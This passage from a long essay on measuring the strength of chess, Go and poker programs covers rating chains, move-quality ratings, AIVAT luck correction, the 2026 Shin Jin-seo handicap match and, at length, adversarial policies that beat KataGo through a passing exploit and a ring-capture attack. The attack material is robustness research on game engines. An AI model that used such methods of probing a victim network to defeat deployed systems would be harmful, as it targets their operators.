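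The fourth route seems more trustworthy because it passes through stronger programs, but it depends on the match in Seoul. Wang and colleagues put AlphaGo Lee 240 points above Lee Sedol, the figure implied by the 4–1 result, and 209 above this copy of AlphaZero. By this route, the copy is 31 points above Lee. If we use the exact interval for the match instead of 240 points, the copy could be anywhere from 370 points below Lee to 709 above. Using this route also means treating the match as if it had been played at one second a move, when each side had two hours.

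A chain of this kind cannot add evidence about AlphaGo Lee, because it would count the 4–1 result twice. For other programs, all the routes assume that if B beats A and C beats B, C will beat A by the margin those two results imply. This is roughly true of ordinary programs, but not of the adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo.

### Inferring a rating from the moves

A strong chess program can now check every move, as the mailing list wanted the professionals to do. In the late 1970s, Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec tested humans and programs on 24 fixed positions, and the scores closely followed the players' ratings. Matej Guid and Bratko later used the program Crafty to judge the moves of world champions in their title matches.

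Regan goes further and converts the quality of the moves into a rating, called an Intrinsic Performance Rating. The program Rybka 3 evaluates essentially all the legal moves in each position. The size of a player's error is the difference between the program's evaluations of the best move and the move played. Regan's statistical model, which he trained on thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700, describes how often players at each level make errors of each size. He then finds the rating that best fits the errors in a particular set of games. He leaves out the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions where one side is already more than three pawns ahead. The model also allows for the fact that people make larger errors when one side has a clear advantage.

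This gives ratings for both Deep Blue matches. Regan's error ranges extend two standard errors on each side, which is very nearly a 95% interval.

| Match | Deep Blue's moves | Kasparov's moves | Deep Blue's lead, from the moves | Deep Blue's lead, from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 | +305 ± 309 | −120 |
| 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 | +265 ± 322 | +58 |

For 1997, the rating estimated from Deep Blue's moves is 2850, almost the same as its performance rating of 2853. Regan had 205 moves to work with, and they determine the rating about as precisely as the results of eight or nine games would, only slightly better than the six actually played.

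The moves give an even less precise estimate of the gap between the players. Regan's method has to rate each player separately, so the errors in both ratings affect the difference, while the score measures the difference directly.

The two methods give very different results for the 1996 match. Kasparov won 4–2, but the moves suggest that Deep Blue was 305 points stronger. The error ranges overlap, so this could be chance, but other figures in Regan's list suggest that the method underrates humans who play computers. He gives Kasparov 2750 ± 305 against Deep Junior and 2475 ± 395 against X3D Fritz, both in 2003. Averaging all four matches, weighted by precision, gives Kasparov a rating of about 2615 ± 140, although his official rating was never below 2775 during those matches.

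Part of the shortfall may be real, because Kasparov played unfamiliar openings and sometimes played badly. But anti-computer play would also lower his rating under this method. A slightly inferior move made to close the position is an error by Rybka's standard, even if it improves the player's chances against a machine. Regan warns that his measure reflects accuracy more than the problems a player sets the opponent, and that it really measures similarity to Rybka 3.

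The method may overrate the machines as well. Deep Thought's move ratings in seven events against humans range from 2205 ± 430 at Hannover to 2955 ± 245 against Miles, Renet and Valvo. Their weighted average is about 2750, nearly 200 points above the machine's official 2552. The stated errors would produce this much scatter only about 1% of the time. Widening the error on the average to match the scatter gives roughly ±195, a range that only just reaches 2552. The gap is also only a hint of bias because Deep Thought changed between events and several of them were American, where ratings had drifted from FIDE's.

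We can still combine three estimates of Deep Blue's strength in 1997, relative to Kasparov's 2795: +58 ± 226 from the match, +55 ± 190 from Deep Blue's own moves, and +105 ± 224 from the projection from Deep Thought. Their weighted average is +71 ± 122. This range is much narrower than the one from the match alone, but it still includes zero. It is also too narrow, because the first two estimates come from the same six games. If Regan's method overrates programs by 200 points, the average falls to −12. The extra evidence rules out a very large gap in either direction, but we still can't tell who was stronger.

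### Counting errors in Go

The choice of which moves to count can reverse the result. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues compared 200 professional games played since 2016 with 200 games from open computer tournaments. They analyzed each position using KataGo with 1,000 visits and counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared to KataGo's best move.

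| Moves counted | Programs' error rate | Professionals' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 200 moves | 0.210 | 0.050 |
| Only while the game was still contested | 0.021 | 0.044 |

On the first count, the programs made four times as many errors as the professionals. This is because programs usually play for the best chance of winning, as AlphaGo did. A program that is safely ahead will give up points to simplify the game, and KataGo's point count includes this as an error. Programs that are hopelessly behind also tend to play on, making desperate invasions when a professional would have resigned. The median final lead was 70.5 points in the program games, compared with 12.4 in the professional games.

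To remove these effects, Cerioli and colleagues followed each game only until KataGo first gave one player more than a 90% chance of winning. The programs' error rate then fell to about half the professionals'.

The second comparison is fairer, but it has a selection problem. A game usually drops out of the sample soon after a program makes a serious early mistake, so the later positions come mostly from games in which neither program had made one. This could make the programs look more accurate than they were. The same happens with professionals, but much more slowly, because their games stay balanced for longer. The 90% limit is also based on KataGo's evaluation, in which a two-point lead may be decisive even if the position would still be a real contest between two humans.

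The tournament programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength, so neither average rate describes a particular program or can be converted into a rating for AlphaGo.

### The engine as judge

Every study of move quality needs a judge stronger than the players. Nobody had one for Go in March 2016, so the professionals' comments could not settle how strong the machine was. Strength alone is not enough, because a strong engine can still be biased.

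Using KataGo to judge moves may favour players whose play resembles its own. Cerioli and colleagues note that its standard may suit programs that also combine neural networks with search, even though KataGo itself was not among the players. Professionals who have trained with such programs since 2016 would benefit too. If a study found modern champions more accurate than Lee Sedol, researchers would have to separate better play from closer imitation of KataGo.

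Engines can also evaluate games under the wrong rules. White's compensation for moving second, called komi, differs between countries. *PGD* (2022), which presents a large dataset of professional games, explains that several early open-source programs handled only one komi and often misjudged human games as a result. These programs also reported only a chance of winning, which swings sharply when the score is close. KataGo estimates the score and accepts different komi, but the researcher has to set the right value. Cerioli and colleagues used 7.5 points throughout, while Japanese title games normally use 6.5. The one-point difference will hardly affect the size of an error, but it can change which positions count as contested.

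The engine used to judge the moves may also have a blind spot. AlphaGo's value network misjudged game four in Seoul for about eight moves, and an engine with the same flaw would have missed the mistake that decided the game. A second engine of a different design is a useful check. Chess endings allow a better one, because computers have produced tables giving the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Guy Haworth proposed rating players against these tables, which makes the verdicts indisputable but tests only a small part of the game.

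Researchers sometimes look for patterns that separate programs from people, without using a judge. *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) measures the distance on the board between successive stones. AlphaGo's distinct pattern is evidence only of a difference in style, though the paper takes it as a clear trace of superhuman ability. Cerioli and colleagues found that this distance increases with skill among human players, but it is also large when a computer chooses its moves at random.

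### How poker players remove the luck

Poker researchers have a better way to get more information out of each game, which they need because the cards matter so much in any single hand. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals. It lost by more than nine big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

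Those figures imply that the result of a single hand varied by about 13 big blinds, roughly 140 times Claudico's average loss. In Deep Blue's match, the variation per game was only about four times the machine's average advantage. Poker players compensate by playing many hands. Claudico's successor Libratus played 120,000 hands in its 2017 match against four professionals, who played from morning to evening for 20 days (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

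AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues developed, reduces the number of hands by subtracting an estimate of the luck. Before each card is dealt, it computes the average value of the program's position over all the cards that could come. After the deal, it compares that average with the value of the position that actually arose:

correction = average value before the card − value after the card

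Suppose half of the possible cards would make the program's position worth +300 chips and the other half −100, an average of +100. If a good card comes and the program wins 350, the correction is 100 − 300 = −200 and the hand counts as +150. If a bad card comes and the program loses 60, the correction is 100 − (−100) = +200 and the hand counts as +140. The raw results differ by 410 chips and the corrected results by 10.

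The two corrections are equally likely and cancel out on average. They would still cancel if the values of +300 and −100 were wrong, because the average before the deal uses the same values. A bad estimate makes the method less effective but does not favour either player.

Good poker players also must choose some actions at random, or opponents could infer their cards from their bets. If the program's developers supply the probability of each action, AIVAT can correct for these choices in the same way. The opponent cannot see the program's cards, so he would have acted the same way if the program had made the same bets with different ones. AIVAT therefore also scores the hand for every holding the program might have had, weighted by the chance that it would have bet as it did with those cards.

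Burch and colleagues report that the combination can reduce the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a 68% reduction in the standard deviation when a small program played itself, which cuts the hands needed to about a tenth (0.32² ≈ 0.10). Much of the gain depends on knowing the program's probabilities. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for the cards, reduced the standard deviation in two-player no-limit hold'em by about 23%, which cuts the hands needed by roughly 40%.

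The correction can change the verdict on a match. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, finished an experiment of 10,000 hands against professionals with an overall loss. Kim and Sandholm write that AIVAT was nevertheless able to show it was superhuman. (Sandholm helped to build both Pluribus and Libratus.)

Kim and Sandholm also show how easily someone could abuse the method. The guarantee against bias holds only if the value estimates are fixed before anyone sees the hands. When they adjusted the estimates to fit the Pluribus data, they got the impossible result that all 14 players had won at least two big blinds per hand. With other adjustments they could "prove", with enormous statistical confidence, that any player had won or that the same player had lost. Someone who rates chess or Go players from their moves can similarly choose the engine, the size of an error and the positions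 to leave out, and should also fix these choices beforehand.

### Why the method does not carry over to chess and Go

AIVAT works because the probabilities behind the luck are known exactly. Each card has a known chance of being dealt, and the developers know how often their program bets. Chess and Go have no cards or hidden information. Apart from who moves first, the luck in a game comes from the players' decisions, which can depend on whether a tired grandmaster notices a tactic.

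We could treat a blunder like an unlucky card. In game two, Kasparov resigned a position that was probably drawn, so the correction would be the average value of his possible decisions minus the value of resigning. But that average depends on how often Kasparov would resign in such a position, which nobody knows. If he almost never would, he was very unlucky and should get back most of the half-point, but if he often would, the correction should be small because the resignation reflects his real strength against Deep Blue.

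A statistical model such as Regan's could supply the missing probabilities, but the result would then depend on the model. If the model overestimates how well humans play against computers, the correction will count their ordinary mistakes as bad luck and give back points they deserved to lose. A bad estimate would therefore shift the rating, whereas in poker it only makes the correction less useful.

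Some programs make random choices during their search. A developer who kept the same version and hardware could in principle rerun such a program many times from each position to find out how often it plays each move. The developer could then correct for the program's luck, though not for the human's.

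## Measuring a large gap with handicap games

Today's Go programs win almost every even game against professionals, but a clean sweep gives only a lower bound on the gap in strength. A program 1,000 Elo points stronger than its opponent would lose about one game in 300, so it would have a 73% chance of winning a hundred in a row. With a lead of 1,500 points, the chance would be 98%. A hundred straight wins would therefore do little to show which lead the program had.

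A handicap gives the weaker player a head start. If it brings the expected score close to one half, a hundred games can measure the remaining difference to within about 68 Elo points. If the program leads by D points in even games and the handicap is worth H points, its lead at that handicap is D − H. The two sides score equally when D = H, so the handicap that produces equal scores measures the gap. This measure can stay in the game's own units, such as stones or pawns. Converting it to Elo is a separate and much less certain step.

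### Stones, pieces and time

In a Go handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. White's komi usually falls to half a point, just enough to prevent a draw. In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse explains that two stones are worth about one and a half extra moves rather than two, because Black would have moved first anyway. In *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, psygo reports that KataGo's evaluations rise by 12 to 15 points of territory per stone.

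The number of handicap stones can mislead if the komi is different. In December 2019, Lee Sedol took a handicap and won the first game of a match against a program, but the program also received komi. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) points out that this made Lee's real advantage smaller than usual.

Chess has no equivalent of adding one more handicap stone in Go. The stronger side can start without a pawn or a piece, but a knight is a far larger handicap than a pawn. Time odds allow smaller steps, but Strangmüller's matches between copies of Komodo showed that their value depends on the time limit.

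In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each one a pawn down. It won 5.5–2.5, which puts it 137 Elo points ahead at that handicap, with an exact interval from −61 to +363. Its lead in even games was presumably larger by the pawn's value in Elo points. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, by 2.5–1.5, but that match is harder to use because each of the four games had a different handicap.

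### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* gives the three results.

| Date | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 moves |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 moves |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 moves |

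A preview by 이 (2026), *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, reports that the Hankyung Media Group hosted the match and the Korea Baduk Association ran it. The two sides had agreed to play all three games regardless of the results, so neither could stop while ahead. The preview also reports that someone had proposed a match between Shin and AlphaGo in April, but Google opposed it. KataGo is open source, so its developer could not have blocked a match in the same way.

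Shin had five hours per game, plus a single 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The Korean newspaper 경향신문's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards that the online Go platform Tygem had set up, but does not specify which of KataGo's many networks Tygem used. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that the program could consider 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

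Two other settings limited KataGo. It had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, and Morse says its special mode for handicap games was off. There is some doubt about the handicap mode, because KataGo's second move in game one was so strange that Morse at first assumed the mode was on, and he considers the move extremely unlikely without it. Publishing the network and the settings would let anyone with similar hardware check.

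Shin could also prepare far better than Kasparov or Lee had, because anyone can download KataGo. He spent months studying it, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In game two he steered KataGo into a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves and played it without error. The sequence settled a quarter of the board in about five minutes and left KataGo less room to catch up.

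Shin's preparation was closer to the anti-computer play of the 1990s than to the exploit that let the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a Go program after giving it nine stones. According to Morse, Shin used no exploit of that kind. He lost the first game and won the next two, which may reflect learning, but if a player wins two of three games, the loss would come first a third of the time by chance.

### What people expected

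Shin's earlier results suggested he would lose. Before game two, he said he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. 경향신문 reports that KataGo had also dominated other professionals when giving them two stones, and had often won when giving three or four.

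FineArt, another strong program, plays professionals online with the same two-stone handicap. Morse puts its win rate at about 90%, and slightly lower against the very best players. Those games are casual and fast, with a minute per move, so a champion would probably do better with five hours and a large prize at stake.

Shin put his chance of beating KataGo at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026). If he meant 10% in each game, his chance of winning at least two games out of three was only 2.8%. But he had chosen the handicap himself, saying that three stones would probably favour him and that two were worth trying.

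### Converting two stones to Elo

Shin's score of two out of three corresponds to a 120-point Elo lead over KataGo at this handicap. The exact 95% interval for his expected score runs from 0.094 to 0.992, or about −390 to +830 Elo. His own forecast of 10% is just inside that interval.

To estimate KataGo's lead in an even game, we have to subtract Shin's lead from the value of the handicap:

D = H − 120

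The hard part is H. The European Go Federation's rating formula offers one estimate. It treats a two-stone handicap as 150 of its own rating points, or one and a half amateur ranks. For a player with a federation rating of r, this converts to

H = 1216 × ln((3300 − r) / (3150 − r))

The two-stone handicap is worth 162 Elo points for an amateur 1-dan and 655, about four times as much, for a professional 9-dan. The amateur is rated 2100, and the professional, at the top of the scale, has a nominal rating of 2940.

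This happens because strong players' results vary less. Suppose a program gains an average of 15 points of territory on its opponent per game. If the standard deviation of that gain is 8 points, the opponent wins about 3% of even games, and the program leads by about 600 Elo. With the same average gain but a standard deviation of only 5 points, the opponent wins about one even game in 740, and the program leads by nearly 1,150 Elo.

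Another estimate comes from the match broadcast, whose win-probability display gave Shin a 99% chance and an 18.5-point lead at the start of the game. These figures apply to players about as strong as the program that produced them, not to a human facing it, which is why Shin could lose game one from such a position. A score of 0.99 converts to 798 Elo, so two stones are worth roughly that much when KataGo plays itself. The true value could be much higher, because the display barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%.

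| Assumption about the handicap | Value of two stones | KataGo's lead in even games | Range from the 2–1 score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation formula, nominal 9-dan | 655 | +535 | −174 to +1,048 |
| Broadcast's 99% | 798 | +678 | −31 to +1,191 |
| Federation formula, player rated 3050 | 1,114 | +994 | +285 to +1,507 |

The last row uses a higher rating for Shin, in case he is stronger than a typical 9-dan. The extra 110 federation points, about one amateur rank, add 459 Elo points to the value of the handicap. At a rating of 3150 the formula would give two stones infinite value, so it is unreliable this close to that limit. KataGo's estimated lead therefore ranges from about 500 to 1,000 Elo points, before allowing for luck in the three games.

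### Are humans closer than even games suggest?

Games between programs imply a larger lead. Wang and colleagues' chain of ratings put KataGo more than 500 points above the top human when it searched 512 positions a move. If the 26,000 variations in Seoul are comparable to those positions, KataGo searched about 50 times as much there. The same chain assumes a gain of 148 points each time the search doubles, which would make KataGo's lead roughly 1,400 points. Shin would then win about one game in 3,000 without a handicap.

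If KataGo led Shin by 1,400 points and the handicap was worth 655, Shin would have had about one chance in 1,800 of winning two or more games. If the handicap was worth 1,114, his chance would have been 7%. The match may therefore be better evidence of what two stones are worth at Shin's level than of KataGo's strength. The estimate of 1,400 is also a long extrapolation and could easily be wrong by several hundred points.

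According to The Korea Times, Shin told reporters that he still could not say with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. His caution fits the interval, which runs from about one win in ten to almost certain victory. If we count his 10% forecast as one win in ten imaginary games and add the real match, he has three wins in thirteen, or 23%. By that estimate, KataGo was still about 200 points stronger at the two-stone handicap.

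Three games still give some information, because a stone is a large unit. By the federation formula, each stone is worth about 437 Elo points to a nominal 9-dan. Shin's interval therefore covers a little under three stones, and the handicap at which he and this KataGo would score equally lies between zero and three. Other evidence makes a handicap near zero implausible, and Shin himself says that winning an even game is impossible.

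The upper end is more informative. Analysts mentioned in The Korea Times thought a human might need six stones. If Shin needed six for an even chance, he would win two out of three games at a two-stone handicap in fewer than one in a hundred million matches. Even if he needed three, he would do it in only about one in 60. So six stones was almost certainly too many against KataGo as it played in Seoul, and two was probably close to a fair handicap.

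Measured by handicap, humans are closer to programs than even games suggest. A program that gains a fraction of a point at a time will win nearly every even game, though it may finish only ten or fifteen points ahead. Morse believes that even a perfect player would gain no more than one full stone, about 14 points, against KataGo. If he is right, future programs can add hundreds of Elo points without being able to give much more handicap.

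The margins in Seoul are a doubtful way to measure the gap more precisely. Shin started about 18.5 points ahead. He lost the entire lead and resigned in game one, gave up about 14 points in game two, and gave up seven in game three, which he won by 11.5. Morse notes that, since fair komi is about 7.5, game three seems to imply that Shin could have kept a game without komi close, but Morse doesn't believe it. Averaging only the two completed games would leave out Shin's worst result.

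### Playing from behind

A handicap also changes what each side has to do. In game three, Shin deliberately gave up points to simplify the position, which is sensible for a player who is far ahead. In 경향신문's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다*, he says that he won by defending his lead, but that defending would rarely be enough in an even game, where he would have to return to his usual fighting style. The match measured how well he could hold a lead against KataGo, so estimating his strength in even games by subtracting the value of two stones assumes that he would play equally well without a lead.

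The program has the opposite task, and its training may not have prepared it for that, as AlphaGo's strange moves at the end of game four against Lee showed. KataGo handles losing positions better because it also tries to improve the score. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, says this lets KataGo find strong moves when it is far behind, which ELF and other programs trained like AlphaZero don't do well.

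Shin still thought KataGo was too cautious. He said in NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* that it sometimes avoided complicated positions and so lost the last game without a major fight. A human who was behind would usually take a risk. If the program's caution made it lose games, the 2–1 score understates its lead in even games.

KataGo's handicap mode addresses this problem. Its developers trained the program in games between two copies, and the copy that searched more learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer wrongly. Morse thinks this mode would have made the fight in game two harder for Shin and might have won it. Turning the mode on could change the fair handicap without changing how KataGo plays an even game.

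Since 2024, chess developers have run versions of the open-source program Leela on the website Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or the queen and use networks trained for those positions. Their opponents have included grandmasters. A knight-odds score is good evidence about the knight-odds network, but the ordinary version of Leela might do much worse from the same position. Adding the value of a knight to that score would therefore give an even-game rating for the knight-odds network, which nobody uses in even games, and not for ordinary Leela.

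Specialised training may also teach a program to rely on human mistakes. *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a thread on a Go forum, discusses a bot that gave professionals handicaps while running on a single graphics card. One poster suspected that its developers had trained it against human games, because it played trick moves rather than good ones. The professionals lost two games with five stones but won with four, although the larger handicap should have made winning easier. With so few games, this probably reflects the individual players and their mistakes more than the value of the fifth stone.

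### Choosing the next handicap

The sponsors want to repeat the match every year. According to Morse, next time they may keep the two stones but let KataGo calculate during Shin's time and turn on its handicap mode. If they change both settings and Shin loses, nobody will know which change caused the loss, or whether he would have lost under the old settings too.

Shin has suggested keeping the two stones but giving two or three points back to KataGo. This allows finer adjustment than changing the number of stones, because komi can change in steps of one point. If a stone is worth 14 points of territory and 437 Elo, three points would be worth about 94 Elo. Near parity, about ten games would be enough to find the fair handicap to within half a stone, provided that KataGo's network, hardware and settings stayed the same.

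## Testing for exploits: the attacks on Go programs

Kasparov and Lee had only a few games to look for weaknesses, and Shin, who had months to prepare, used no known exploit in Seoul. A computer can search much more thoroughly because it can play the same program a million times. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the paper whose chain of ratings put KataGo far above the best humans, mainly describes such a search. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program that learns only to beat one other program, called the victim. The adversary won almost every game against KataGo, but a novice could beat the adversary.

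### Training against a frozen KataGo

The adversary learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, which had learned Go by playing itself. The adversary trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

To choose a move, a Go program has to predict the replies. Programs that train by self-play assume that the opponent chooses moves as they do, which would have been wrong here. Instead, at each of KataGo's turns in its search, the adversary ran KataGo's policy network and took a move from its output. This required access to the network's output for any position, but not to its weights. The prediction was imperfect because it left out KataGo's own search. Including that search would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

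The adversary started with a random network, which would have lost every game to a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo first and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. Once the adversary could beat the newest version playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. The adversary's network stayed small and needed about a fiftieth of KataGo's computation per position.

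### The first attack used the passing rule

A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. KataGo's training rules skip this step, so a dead stone still counts unless the opponent has captured it.

The first adversary took one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed instead of capturing them. The adversary then passed too and won when the game was scored. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

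The attack exposed a real flaw in KataGo, even though KataGo would have won these games easily under human scoring. Wang and colleagues report that they had set KataGo to play by the rules it trained on, and that its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% just before it lost. The flaw has little bearing on how KataGo would do against people, and it disappeared when KataGo searched even 32 positions a move.

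The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary trained against the corrected program found a more serious weakness.

### How the cyclic attack works on the board

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures it.

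Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary began a small square group that looked dead, and KataGo later surrounded it. From move 74 the adversary slowly built a second wall outside KataGo's stones, which by then formed a closed loop around the small group.

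Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer be saved. In games KataGo loses this way, its estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

### Earlier sightings of the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, already knew that Go programs misjudge rings. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says the problem was first noticed in about 2020 or 2021. He says he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo at the time, and that all of them made the same mistake.

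Wu suspects that the networks learn a faulty way of counting. In a post that luigi quotes in the thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he compares it to walking along a group in every direction and adding up the liberties until the group ends. A ring has no end, so the count includes the same liberties several times and the group looks far safer than it is. He estimates that this method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of natural positions. Self-play therefore does very little to train a network out of it.

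He says that this is not proven. His main evidence is KataGo's predictions of who will own each point at the end of the game. When he edited positions one change at a time, the large errors in these predictions appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring, not when he only surrounded a group. Wang and colleagues found something similar inside the network. Changing one stone to break a ring hardly altered the state of the game but strongly changed a few channels in one of the later layers.

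Specialists had therefore known about the misjudgement for a year or two without knowing that it could reliably decide games. Large rings are rare, and nobody had shown how to make KataGo build one every time. Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only after their adversary had found it. Anyone testing a program can start, with little effort, from a developer's list of misjudgements that look harmless.

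### Results against stronger search

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans in ordinary play. At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The win rate in the last row comes from only 50 games, so its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, which still excludes 50%.

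Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The percentage is probably a little high, because Wang and colleagues used a lower bound for KataGo's computing power. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later estimated it at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

More search does help KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary had learned to set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. In five positions from games lost at one million visits,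 KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

The adversary does not beat KataGo by looking further ahead. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search did not help. On the KGS Go server, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

### Kellin Pelrine's games

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. He first sets up a small group for the program to surround. He then surrounds the program's ring around it and secures the capture before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

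The press figure of 14 wins in 15 comes from Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, says it was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, ranked 9 dan. In the one game Pelrine lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A top human player given nine stones would be almost certain to beat anyone.

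RobertJasiek complains that the Financial Times article does not make clear which program lost. He calls Pelrine "a strong US amateur", while the researchers call him an expert, and neither description gives his rank. His rank may not matter much, because another poster in the thread mentions a 5-kyu player, a middling amateur, who had reported exploiting the same weakness two months earlier.

Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each played with 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, at up to 40,000 visits, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It had trained only against KataGo and was still predicting KataGo's replies. A person who understands the attack can adapt it to a new opponent, so the adversary's low score against an unfamiliar program may understate how exploitable that program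 is.

### Why one rating cannot describe both results

A score of 14 out of 15 puts Pelrine 458 Elo points above the bot, with an exact interval from +131 to +1,109. If the bot was about as strong as KataGo with 512 visits, it was some 500 points above the top human on the corrected chain of ratings. Nobody believes the result this implies, that Pelrine is about 958 points above the world number one and should beat him in about 249 games out of 250.

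The arithmetic fails because the Elo system gives each player one rating, so the leads around any closed loop of players must add up to zero. Here Pelrine leads KataGo, KataGo leads the world number one, and the number one leads Pelrine. All three leads are positive, so no set of ratings can fit them.

By the European federation's formula, a 17-kyu player is about 2,500 points below a nominal 9-dan professional, which puts the adversary roughly 3,000 points below KataGo. A player that far behind should win about one game in 30 million. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, which converts to a lead of 623 points.

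Averaging the results over all opponents does not help. Suppose KataGo won all 85 of its games against ordinary professionals and one of 15 against Pelrine. If we treat its opponents as equally rated, a score of 86 out of 100 puts it 315 points above them. That estimate is much too low for games against the professionals and much too high for games against Pelrine. It also depends on how many of the 100 games happened to be against Pelrine.

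Training an opponent only to beat KataGo produced such a loop, though some theorists had expected loops to become rare at high levels of skill. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument that results in games like Go grow more consistent as the players improve, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. This may well hold among players who are all trying to play good Go.

We therefore need two strength estimates for KataGo, one against ordinary opponents and one against the best known exploit. Unless the program changes, the second can only fall as people find better exploits. If an adversary wins 97.3% of its games, the best possible opponent would win at least about that often, and a better attack may exist.

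### Training KataGo on ring positions

Wu began fixing the weakness in December 2022. He picked ring positions by hand from the adversary's games, added variations of his own, and started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from them. In early 2023, he reported in RobertJasiek's thread that the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the capture. He thought an attacker who prepared the capture from further away could probably still win.

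By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win a game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, which added about 50% to its training computation. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with two later networks. The December 2023 network had trained on ring positions for a full year, but a new cyclic adversary still beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary exploited a different weakness by arranging the position so that KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones. KataGo then had to capture a stone back but could not, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life.

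Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other adversary had lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger, oblong rings and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

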